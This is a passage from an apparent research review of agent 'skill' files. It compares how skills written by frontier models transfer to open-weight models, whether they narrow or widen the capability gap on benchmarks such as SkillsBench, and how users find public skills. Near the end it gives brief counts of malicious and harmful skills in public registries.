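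Telling a flawed skill from a model's lack of ability requires examining individual failures. In *EVOMOSKILL* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model compares each failed run with a successful one on the same task. The system edits the skill if it left out a necessary action or gave misleading advice. It leaves the skill unchanged if the weaker model took the right actions and still failed, or if the cause is unclear, so its category for missing ability also includes unexplained failures.

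The clearest case of missing ability comes from Tang and colleagues, who had Qwen-3.5-4B develop skills for answering questions about long documents. Its own score fell from 30.2% to 28.5% when it used them, but the same skills raised Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had therefore written a sound procedure that it could not follow reliably. In the logs, small models lost track of the detailed search instructions in long documents and went back to their usual way of reading.

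Scripts can extend the range of tasks a model can complete, because a program performs steps that the model would otherwise have to get right. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older closed model from OpenAI, to turn records of successful runs into a library of tested Python functions. The model that uses the library only has to choose a function and supply its inputs. The library for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, had five functions. When GPT-4o used them, one call replaced 5.6 basic actions on average and as many as 33.

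Guo and colleagues then gave the unchanged library to two small open-weight models. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 61.2% to 91.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, above the 96.3% that GPT-4o reached without the library. The gains were smaller on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The 4B model rose from 10.1% to 18.7% and the 9B model from 21.2% to 23.9%.

The method suits tasks where the same action in the same state always has the same result. ALFWorld fits that description well, websites less so. Even with GPT-4o, 21.5% of the calls on WebArena ended in an error, compared with none on ALFWorld. The method also needs successful runs to learn from. Replacing the functions with written descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld only from 99.3% to 97.0%. Guo and colleagues did not repeat that test with the Qwen models, which might depend more on the code.

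### Files from closed models that worked on open-weight ones

The small Qwen models are far from the best open-weight models of 2026, so tests on larger ones are more relevant to the releases that concern risk assessors. Yan and colleagues gave files that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with OpenSkill for SkillsBench tasks, unchanged, to three open-weight models (Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3) and to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model. They report that the files transferred effectively. Files from a second automatic method, Memento, also worked reasonably well on the four models.

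With files from a third method, AutoSkill, the models scored lower than they did with no skill file. Yan and colleagues suggest that these files were too closely tied to the model that wrote them. A simpler explanation is that the files were poor. AutoSkill did not help Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with it and 25.5% with no skill file.

Tang and colleagues provide the most complete figures on moving skill files from a closed model to open-weight ones. They developed skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash for four benchmarks, then tested them on three Qwen models and Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher with the skill than without it. The gains averaged 17.0 points and ranged from 0.1 for Gemma on long documents to 35.2 for Qwen-3.6-27B on spreadsheets. Among the Qwen models, the average gain rose with model size, from 12.2 points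 for the smallest to 25.1 for the largest.

Gemini's skills beat those the open-weight model had developed for itself in eight of the 16 combinations and tied in one, so again, a user with tasks for the model to practise on had little need for skills written by a frontier model. A user without such tasks has only the transferred file, so the relevant comparison for them is between that file and no skill.

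These results hold only if the model reads the skill. A small model with a large skill collection may get none of the gain because it never opens the right file.

### When a file does harm

Tang and colleagues also found that in seven of the 56 combinations where one model used skills developed with another, the model scored lower than it did with no skill. In the worst case, spreadsheet skills from Qwen-3.5-4B cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The same skills cut Gemma-4-31B's score from 48.3% to 37.1%. The workarounds that the small model had written for itself kept Gemini from writing complete scripts, and Gemini used up its limited turns on piecemeal diagnostic checks before it could finish.

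Five of the seven harmful combinations involved a stronger model using skills from Qwen-3.5-4B, the weakest of the source models. The case that matters for open-weight risk is the reverse, in which a weaker model uses skills written by a stronger one. The only harm in that direction was on long documents, where Qwen-3.5-4B's score fell from 30.2% to 25.4% with skills from Qwen-3.6-27B.

Lan and colleagues found harm in that direction much more often. Their skills came from public collections, and nobody had used scores on the benchmark to revise them, whereas Tang and colleagues' skills had passed repeated tests on similar tasks. This difference probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

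In a more direct comparison, Feng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write one skill per benchmark from a description, example tasks and records of solutions, without revising it. Four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-4B) then used these skills on five benchmarks. Of the 20 results, seven were better than with no skill, eight were worse and five were the same. When GPT-5.6 Sol instead revised a library of skills over many rounds, using the open-weight model's own attempts, all 20 results improved. Kimi K2.6's average score rose from 49.7% to 67.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.5% to 72.6%.

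Skills written by experts can also lower an open-weight model's scores. Yang and colleagues gave human-written skills to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on six benchmarks, and scores fell in six of the 12 cases. Skills that SkillOpt had revised for each model raised scores in all 12, by an average of 19.2 points for the smaller model and 9.1 for the larger. An open-weight user therefore can't count on an untested file to help, even if its author is capable, but files revised on the model that would use them helped consistently on these benchmarks.

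### How much of the gain survives the move

Revising a file for every model costs time and tokens, so many users will take one developed for another model. One way to measure what they give up is to compare the gain from the transferred file with the gain from a file developed for the target model. If N is the score with no skill, T the score with the transferred file and D the score with the file developed for the target, the surviving share is

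(T − N) / (D − N).

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's spreadsheet skill file to two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-5.4-mini gained 9.4 points from it, or 82% of the 11.4 points it gained from its own file. GPT-5.4-nano gained 3.0 points, or 16% of the 19.0 it gained from its own file. Feng and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the libraries in that study, but it developed each one by observing a particular model at work. The table shows the results for two Qwen models using a library developed on Claude Opus 4.6.

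| Study | Moved from | Moved to | Task | No skill (%) | Transferred (%) | Developed for target (%) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B (open) | Household chores | 40.3 | 80.6 | 86.6 | 87% |
| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B (open) | Household chores | 32.1 | 64.9 | 88.1 | 59% |
| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B (open) | Search questions | 72.3 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 32% |
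| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B (open) | Search questions | 68.2 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 33% |
| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B (open) | Spreadsheets | 22.5 | 39.3 | 42.9 | 82% |
| Feng and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B (open) | Spreadsheets | 9.6 | 23.6 | 28.9 | 73% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
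| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | Mathematics | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | Mathematics | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |

The mathematics result for GPT-5.4-nano exceeds 100% because the transferred file happened to outperform the one developed for that model. The denominator for this result is only four points, so a small change in either score would change the share considerably.

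Feng and colleagues tested 18 transfers of skill libraries between models, 12 of them to open-weight models. Every transfer beat using no skills but scored below the library developed for the target model. Similarity between the models seems to help. Qwen3.5-4B did better on all three benchmarks with a library developed on Qwen3-32B than with one developed on Opus 4.6, and the gap on household chores was large (82.1% to 64.9%). A frontier model that writes skills for open-weight users would therefore benefit from seeing an open-weight model's practice runs, which anyone can produce because the weights are public.

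*SKILLADAM* (2026), which tests another method of revising skills, reports higher transfer figures, but only for closed models. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.9% on six benchmarks with no skill and 67.8% with skills developed on GPT-5.5. The paper reports this as 81.3% "retention", meaning the smaller model's score divided by the larger one's. That measure includes what the smaller model could already do without the skill. On search questions, retention was 90.2%, but it would have been 86.7% with no skill, and the file raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only three points.

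The same experiment included skills that SkillOpt had developed on GPT-5.5. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.4% with the transferred skill, compared with 47.5% when Yang and colleagues developed one for it directly. The score a model gets with a skill developed for it is therefore not an upper limit on what it can reach with a skill from a stronger model. On household chores, however, SkillOpt's transferred skill lowered the score from 73.1% to 66.4%, while SkillAdam's raised it to 82.8%. Both skills had improved GPT-5.5, so testing them only on the stronger model would not have shown which one would harm the weaker model.

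## Whether skills narrow the gap or raise both sides

Users of closed models can usually install the same skill files as users of open-weight ones. The SkillsBench files raised the score of the open-weight GLM 5.1 by 25.7 points, but they also raised GPT-5.5's by 15.8. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 gained more than twice as much as the open-weight model tested with it. An open-weight model's gain alone therefore does not show whether it has caught up with closed models.

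### Two ways to compare

Let O₀ and O₁ be the open-weight model's pass rates without and with skills, and C₀ and C₁ the closed model's. The mixed comparison sets the open-weight model with skills against the closed model without them:

M = O₁ − C₀.

The like-for-like gap puts both models in the same condition, so it has one value without skills and one with them:

G₀ = C₀ − O₀ and G₁ = C₁ − O₁.

Rearranging these terms shows what each measure depends on:

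M = (O₁ − O₀) − G₀

G₁ − G₀ = (C₁ − C₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

M is positive whenever skills raise the open-weight model's score by more than the initial gap, no matter how much the same skills would raise the closed model's score. The like-for-like gap shrinks only if the open-weight model gains more than the closed one. Suppose skills raise a closed model from 50% to 80% and an open-weight model from 45% to 55%. The open-weight model with skills now beats the closed model without them by 5 points, but the like-for-like gap has grown from 5 points to 25.

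The mixed comparison is still useful for checking whether an open-weight model with a good skill file does better than a closed model did when last tested without one.

### A narrower gap on SkillsBench

SkillsBench gives every model the same human-curated skill files. The table compares five open-weight models with GPT-5.5, using Li and colleagues' results from the OpenHands harness. GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3% with the files.

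| Open-weight model | No skill (%) | With skills (%) | Gap to GPT-5.5, no skills (points) | Gap to GPT-5.5, both with skills (points) | Mixed comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 8.9 | +6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 13.3 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 24.6 | 17.2 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 22.6 | −6.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 32.4 | −16.6 |

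The gap narrowed for all five models, but by very different amounts. GLM 5.1 made up more than half of its deficit, while MiniMax M2.7 made up one point, less than a single task is worth on an 87-task benchmark.

GPT-5.5 is not unusual among the closed models. The nine that ran in OpenHands gained 12.2 points on average, while these five open-weight models gained 20.7. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points, and GLM 5.1 went from 13.0 points behind it to 4.3 ahead.

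Percentage points can mislead when models start from different levels, because a gain near the top or bottom of the scale is harder to achieve than one in the middle. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), allow for this by stretching the ends of the scale. On that scale, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM 5.1 falls from 0.78 to 0.38, which means its odds of passing were 2.2 times GLM's without skills and 1.5 times with them. The narrowing is therefore not a product of the percentage scale. GPT-5.5's lead over MiniMax M2.7 falls from 1.57 to 1.35, a somewhat clearer improvement for MiniMax than in percentage points.

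The results are less favourable by normalised gain, the share of its remaining room for improvement that a model closed. GLM 5.1 closed 38.1%, more than GPT-5.5's 32.6%, but the other four models closed between 20.5% and 31.8%. Only GLM 5.1 narrowed the gap with GPT-5.5 by every measure.

The choice of harness matters as much as the choice of scale. GLM 5.1 ran only in OpenHands, but the next table also includes the three closed models' results in their developers' own harnesses. A negative number means GLM 5.1 was ahead.

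| Closed model | Harness | Lead over GLM 5.1, no skills (points) | Lead over GLM 5.1, both with skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 9.4 | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 1.1 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 3.3 | 2.4 |

All three closed models stayed ahead of GLM 5.1 when run in their own developers' harnesses. Kimi K2.6's deficit against GPT-5.5 in Codex barely changed, from 13.4 to 12.5 points, and MiniMax M2.7's grew from 28.7 to 31.6. Using the same harness for every model isolates the effect of the model. The developer's harness is closer to what a paying user has, but comparing its results with those from OpenHands gives the closed model an advantage that no open-weight model in the study received.

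### A wider gap with SkillOpt

The SkillOpt experiments gave the opposite result. GPT-5.5 revised a separate file for each model and benchmark, using that model's own attempts. The averages below come from the six benchmark scores Yang and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 and for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the larger of their two open-weight models. The averages also cover two other kinds of file tested on the same tasks.

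| Skill file | GPT-5.5 (%) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (%) | Like-for-like gap (points) | Mixed comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 55.9 | 2.9 | n/a |
| Written by GPT-5.5 in one pass | 66.5 | 55.9 | 10.5 | −2.8 |
| Written by human experts | 73.7 | 53.9 | 19.8 | −4.9 |
| Revised for each model by SkillOpt | 82.3 | 65.0 | 17.3 | +6.2 |

GPT-5.5's lead over Qwen is six times as large when both models have SkillOpt files as when neither does. Qwen with its SkillOpt files beats the unaided GPT-5.5 by 6.2 points, but someone who saw only that comparison would wrongly conclude that skills had let a fairly small open-weight model overtake a frontier model.

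The initial gap is small partly because of one odd result. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about Treasury documents, GPT-5.5 scored 33.1% with no skill, below both Qwen (45.9%) and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 (50.0%). With a SkillOpt file it scored 72.1%, so it evidently had the ability but was approaching the task the wrong way. Without OfficeQA, the gap still grows, from 6.0 to 15.7 points. It also grows from 3.8 to 7.4 points if GPT-5.4 is the closed model.

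Most of the growth came from three benchmarks. The gap grew from 3.6 to 33.2 points on spreadsheets and from 6.4 to 25.3 points on mathematics. On OfficeQA, Qwen went from leading by 12.8 points to trailing by 25.0. The gap shrank only on the household chores of ALFWorld, from 23.9 to 13.4 points, where GPT-5.5 had reached 95.5% and had little room left to improve. Even there, GPT-5.5's lead grew in log-odds, from 1.24 to 1.53.

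A third way to report gains is relative to the starting score, but this can obscure a widening gap. The average score of Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller open-weight model, rose from 38.6% to 57.9%. That is a relative gain of 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.5, yet the gap between the two models grew from 20.1 to 24.4 points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, cites several studies in which weaker models had larger relative gains. It presents the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies used different harnesses and definitions of gain. Even if the pattern holds, a weaker model can have a larger relative gain without catching up.

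### Model size and files that help the stronger model

WikiSkill's results suggest that some open-weight models can keep pace with a closed one, provided they are large enough. Tang and colleagues had each model develop its own skills for five benchmarks. The average gain was 12.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 17.5 for the 9-billion model and 23.9 for the 27-billion model. The smaller models fell further behind the largest, even though the 9-billion model with skills (47.4%) beat the 27-billion model without them (39.4%).

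Gemini 3.5 Flash, the closed model in the study, gained 18.6 points. Its lead over Qwen-3.6-27B therefore appears to halve, from 10.1 to 4.8 points. But Gemini had a perfect score on ALFWorld's validation tasks before the process began, so the method never produced a skill for it there. The table covers only the other four benchmarks.

| Model | No skill (%) | Own skills (%) | Gap to Gemini, no skills (points) | Gap to Gemini, both with own skills (points) |
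|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 40.4 | 63.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 36.1 | 59.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39.0 | 52.5 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.7 | 43.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 26.6 | 34.7 | 13.8 | 29.0 |

Qwen-3.6-27B kept up almost exactly, while the other three open-weight models fell behind. Gemma-4-31B is slightly larger than Qwen-3.6-27B but gained far less, so parameter count explains only part of the difference. Giving the open-weight models Gemini's files instead of their own barely changes this pattern. The gap becomes 2.5 points for Qwen-3.6-27B and between 10.7 and 24.9 points for the others.

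Skill files adapted to a weak model can also help a strong one. Lan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on spreadsheet tasks, and it passed 59.0% with no skill, 67.5% with Anthropic's original file, 76.5% with the version repaired for GPT-4.1-mini, and 81.3% with the version repaired for GPT-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that even a strong model performs some steps inconsistently, and that writing those steps down makes it more reliable.

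How much the repair appears to narrow the gap depends on which file GPT-5.4 has. GPT-4.1-mini trailed GPT-5.4 by 42.0 points when both had the original file. When only GPT-4.1-mini got the repaired file, the gap fell to 19.0 points, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the repair closes 55% of the original gap. When both got the repaired file, the gap was 28.0 points, a reduction of one third. GPT-5.4-mini trailed GPT-5.4 by 11.0 points with no skill, 28.0 with the original file and 29.8 with the repaired one.

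All of these models are closed. Lan and colleagues did not test a strong model with the files they had repaired for the small Qwen models. Still, the GPT-5.4 result shows that improvements made for a weaker model can benefit a stronger one at least as much. Users of closed models can also get any published file that was adapted to an open-weight model.

### Why the results differ

A simple model can produce both outcomes. Suppose a model completes a task only if it finds a suitable procedure, with probability q, and then carries it out correctly, with probability a. Its pass rate is

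p = q × a.

A model's pass rate is q, the chance that it finds the right procedure, times a, the chance that it then carries the procedure out correctly. A perfect skill file supplies the procedure, which raises q to 1 for every model, so the remaining gap is the difference in a. Suppose a is 0.8 for the closed model and 0.6 for the open-weight one, which makes the gap with the file 20 points. If the closed model finds the right procedure 90% of the time without the file and the open-weight model 50%, their pass rates start at 72% and 30%, and the file narrows the gap from 42 points to 20. If both find it only half the time, they start at 40% and 30%, and the file widens the gap from 10 points to 20.

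Skills therefore narrow the gap where the closed model leads because it knows what to do, and widen it where neither model knows what to do and the closed one executes better. The spreadsheet results from SkillOpt look like the second case. Both models solved about 40% of the tasks unaided, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of the benchmark's own conventions, such as writing calculated values instead of formulas. Once a file supplied these conventions, GPT-5.5 made far better use of them than the other model did. GLM 5.1's results on SkillsBench look more like the first case, though no study has measured q and a separately.

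SkillsBench's results by field fit the same account. Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and harness, skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data covering specialist procedures in the first two fields less well than ordinary programming. A skill adds little where models already know the procedure, so it can hardly narrow or widen the gap. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested older closed models on data-science tasks and found that skills had no reliable effect on small, standard or reasoning models.

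Real models also fail to follow a file they have read, so q can stay well below 1. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely 19 combinations of model and harness followed the instructions in about 500 published skills. An AI judge scored each result out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 and GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, while Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 were in a group that scored about 57 to 60. This may help explain why GLM 5.1 gained more on SkillsBench than the other open-weight models, but it explains Kimi's results less well, since Kimi gained 20.6 points there despite its low score.

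A gap in scores can also shrink because the stronger models are close to the maximum score, even when the underlying difference in ability has not shrunk. *NIBench* (2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 neuroimaging tasks, with and without a written analysis protocol in the instructions. The protocol cut the gap between the best closed and best open-weight scores by about half, from 0.291 to 0.149. But the best closed score with the protocol was 0.994 out of 1. The credit missed fell from 0.051 to 0.006 for the best closed result and from 0.342 to 0.155 for the best open-weight result, so the closed side removed a larger share of its errors. The smaller gap is still real for someone who needs one of these analyses done, because ability beyond what the task requires is of no use to them.

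The difference between shared and tailored files does not fully explain why the gap narrowed in SkillsBench and widened in SkillOpt. SkillsBench used shared files and SkillOpt tailored its files, but the SkillOpt study also included human-written files that were the same for every model, and these widened the gap slightly more than the tailored ones (to 19.8 points, against 17.3). Tailoring seems to protect a weaker model from instructions that do not suit it, without removing the stronger model's advantage.

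Size is a more plausible explanation. GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much larger than the Qwen and Gemma models that Yang and Tang and their colleagues tested, and are closer to what a well-resourced user would choose. But size does not predict every result. Qwen3.5-4B gained about twice as much from SkillOpt as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mainly because of very large gains on household chores and mathematics.

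### Results for later models

The evaluation company Vals AI has since run the SkillsBench tasks of Li and colleagues on models newer than GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and the others in these studies, with results up to 19 November 2026. An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has the highest score with skills, at 69.8%. The best closed model, Grok 4.5, scored 66.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%. A test run cost $0.09 on average with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $4.52 with Fable 5.1. DeepSeek published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run and modify it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

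The like-for-like gap with skills has disappeared on these tasks. It is unclear whether skills closed it, because Vals AI shows the gain from skills for only ten of its 36 entries, and not for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks are also public, so developers can tune their models for them. The ranking does not closely follow general ability, since GPT-5.6 Luna (60.5%) beat the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol (54.1%). The list includes no GPT-6 or Kimi K3 models.

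The ten published gains show that skills narrowed some gaps and widened others. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points to reach 65.9%, which implies about 44.9% without skills. Its lead over the open-weight DeepSeek V4 fell from 17.6 to 14.6 points, while its lead over the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B rose from 25.8 to 27.8. GLM 5.1's strong showing in the earlier study did not carry over to GLM 5.2, which trailed GPT-5.5 by 17.1 points with skills, almost twice GLM 5.1's deficit.

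Figures for the same model can differ between the two sets of results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points from skills in the original study and 21.2 in the later one, both times in OpenHands. GPT-5.5's score with skills was 67.3% in one and 62.2% in the other. These differences of five to eight points between two teams' runs are nearly as large as the 9.9 points by which GLM 5.1 narrowed the gap, and larger than the changes for Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

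Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (November 2026) compare open-weight models like for like with a newer closed model in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*. They used Claude to write skills for Pegasus, a system that runs large scientific computations, then revised the files with Claude's help where several open-weight models had failed in the same way. On 12 tasks that asked for a complete workflow, an AI judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 0.820 out of 1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.761, over three or four attempts per task. The difference of 0.059 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.097. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.670 and Qwen 3.8 27B 0.578.

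The best open-weight model came close to Claude when both had the skill files. Thareja and colleagues did not run either model without them, so the files may have narrowed a larger gap or left a small one unchanged.

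## How skill files reach users of open-weight models

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 passed 21.8% of one set of SkillsBench tasks with no skills and 38.9% with skills that experts had chosen for the tasks. The model passed only 19.8% when it had to search a collection of about 34,000 public skills that did not include the expert-chosen ones. Most experiments give the model a suitable skill file, so their results apply only to users who can find such a file, make one or get it from someone else.

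### The public supply

Skills have no central registry. Authors mostly publish them in public repositories on GitHub, and websites such as SkillsMP and skills.sh index them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, has its own registry, ClawHub.

Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in a January snapshot. The total consists of 1,773,213 marketplace listings, 234,896 skills collected directly from GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partners. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each group but not between groups, so a skill found both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice.

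*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the files themselves. In July 2026 it found 3,797,117 skill files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories. About half were exact copies of another file, which left 1,877,981 distinct ones. The true number is higher because GitHub's search omits inactive repositories, very large files and most copied repositories.

Skill registries vary widely in size. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and that about 87% of them were still available to download. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 68,096 in mid-July, although authors were adding far fewer skills by May than at the March peak.

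Models write a substantial share of these files, but nobody knows how large. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found explicit signs of AI generation in 14.4% of 138,133 distinct public skills, which is a minimum because many generated files carry no such sign. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the signature of an AI agent or bot on over a third of later edits to skills. Neither figure gives the share written by frontier models.

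Users of open-weight models can install the same skill files as everyone else. The *Client Showcase*, the Agent Skills standard's official list of compatible products, has 33 entries. They include Claude Code, Codex, and open-source harnesses such as OpenHands and Goose, which work with models from any developer. Installing a skill usually means running one command or copying a folder, and downloading it from a public repository requires no account with the company whose model wrote it.

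### Finding the right file

Liu and colleagues tested how much of a skill's benefit remains when the model has to find the file. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under six conditions, three times per task in each condition. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model used a different harness and searched for skills itself.

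In the easiest condition, the model had the curated skills and an instruction to load them all. In the next, it had the same files but decided which to open. Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant skills to bring the total to five files. In the two search conditions, the model picked five skills from the whole collection, which included the curated files in one case and excluded them in the other.

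| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, model told to load all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, model chooses | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Curated skills with distractors | 43.5 | n/a | 33.7 |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

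Liu and colleagues plot Kimi's result with distractors but give no figure for it.

Qwen lost almost half of its gain when it had to choose among the files. Claude lost less at this step but much more once distractors were present, and it then loaded all the curated skills in only 31% of attempts. Kimi opened files more readily than Claude and did no better when told to load everything. A user who knows which file a task needs can avoid this loss by telling the model to open it.

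Searching caused further losses. With the best search method, in which Claude wrote and revised its own queries, the top five results contained 65.5% of the curated skills on average. A single search with the task description found 47.0%. When the models had to find the curated skills in the collection, Kimi kept about two-thirds of its gain from them and Qwen kept more than half, but Claude kept only 30%.

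Without the curated files, both open-weight models scored slightly below their results with no skills, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude still gained 3.0 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring unhelpful files. Claude opened a skill in 16% of these attempts, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen.

When all the models had the same access to skills, Claude's lead over the open-weight models narrowed if the large public collection included the curated files and widened if it did not. Claude led Kimi by 13.6 points with no skills, by 6.6 when the collection included the curated files and by 18.6 when it lacked them. Its lead over Qwen was 14.9, 13.4 and 18.7 points in the same three conditions.

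The curated files may match the tasks unrealistically well. One task is to find the days on which certain US rivers flooded. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which together come close to a full solution. A skill can comply with SkillsBench's rules against leaked answers and still cover almost exactly what one task requires, and few users will find a public file that fits so well.

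General files can still help with more common work. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in programming and system administration, and its designers did not have skills in mind. With skills from the collection, Claude's score rose from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. Liu and colleagues then had each model try the task, judge which files had helped and combine the useful parts into new skills before its final attempt. This raised Claude's score to 65.5%, Kimi's to 56.2% and Qwen's to 49.1%. Kimi's total gain of 9.6 points was larger than Claude's 7.8, and no closed model helped it search for skills or rewrite them.

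Rewriting helped little when the collection had no suitable file. On SkillsBench without the curated skills, Kimi scored 23.1% and Qwen 21.5% with rewriting, about a point above their scores with no skills. Rewriting also lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7% when the collection included the curated skills. An AI judge rated the files found for Terminal-Bench as more relevant than those found for SkillsBench without the curated skills. This fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting improves useful material but rarely supplies what is missing.

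Smaller open-weight models have particular trouble deciding when to open a skill file. Wang and colleagues tested agents on tasks that depended on a rule added when a skill was revised, and measured how much more often the agents took the required action with the new version than with the old one. When the agents had to decide whether to read the file, three open-weight models kept about 38% of the improvement on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it.

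### Quality and harmful files

Public skills are, on average, much lower in quality than those used in benchmarks. Li and colleagues scored skills from 0 to 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, compared with 10.1 for the skills in SkillsBench, which the researchers had selected from the top quarter.

Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8% of public skills, but that figure includes trivial faults such as repeating the skill's name as a heading. More seriously, 52.3% of the skills do not explain when an agent should use them. In a simple search test, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description met the standard's requirements and 82.6% if it did not. Poor descriptions therefore make a skill somewhat harder to find, though the test did not measure whether better descriptions would help an agent complete more tasks.

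Developers often use downloaded skill files with little or no change. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) matched skills in public software projects with their sources on skills.sh. About 70% of the matched files were nearly identical to the original, and developers left 53% unchanged after adopting them. This matters because open-weight models gained most reliably from files revised on the model that would use them.

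Public registries also contain files that attack the person who installs them, for example by stealing data. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven registries. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 manually confirmed cases from a scan of ClawHub, which left other suspicious files unchecked. These files endanger users of open-weight models and are a reason to avoid unfamiliar skills, but they do not make the model more useful for misuse.

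The skills that matter for misuse are those meant to harm someone else. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues classed 4,858 of 98,440 skills (4.93%) as harmful in this sense. The rate was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on a second registry, Skills.Rest. Their categories, based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, include 14 for prohibited uses and seven for high-risk uses such as medical or financial advice. A high-risk skill counts as harmful if it neither requires human review nor discloses that the advice comes from AI.

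About 29% of the category labels are for high-risk advice, while weapons development accounts for 24 skills, or 0.4% of the labels. Cyberattacks are the largest category, with 1,134 skills. A model classified the skills from their names, descriptions and section headings, so the count reflects what the files are meant for and does not measure whether their instructions work. In a check by human reviewers, about a quarter of the skills the model flagged were not harmful.

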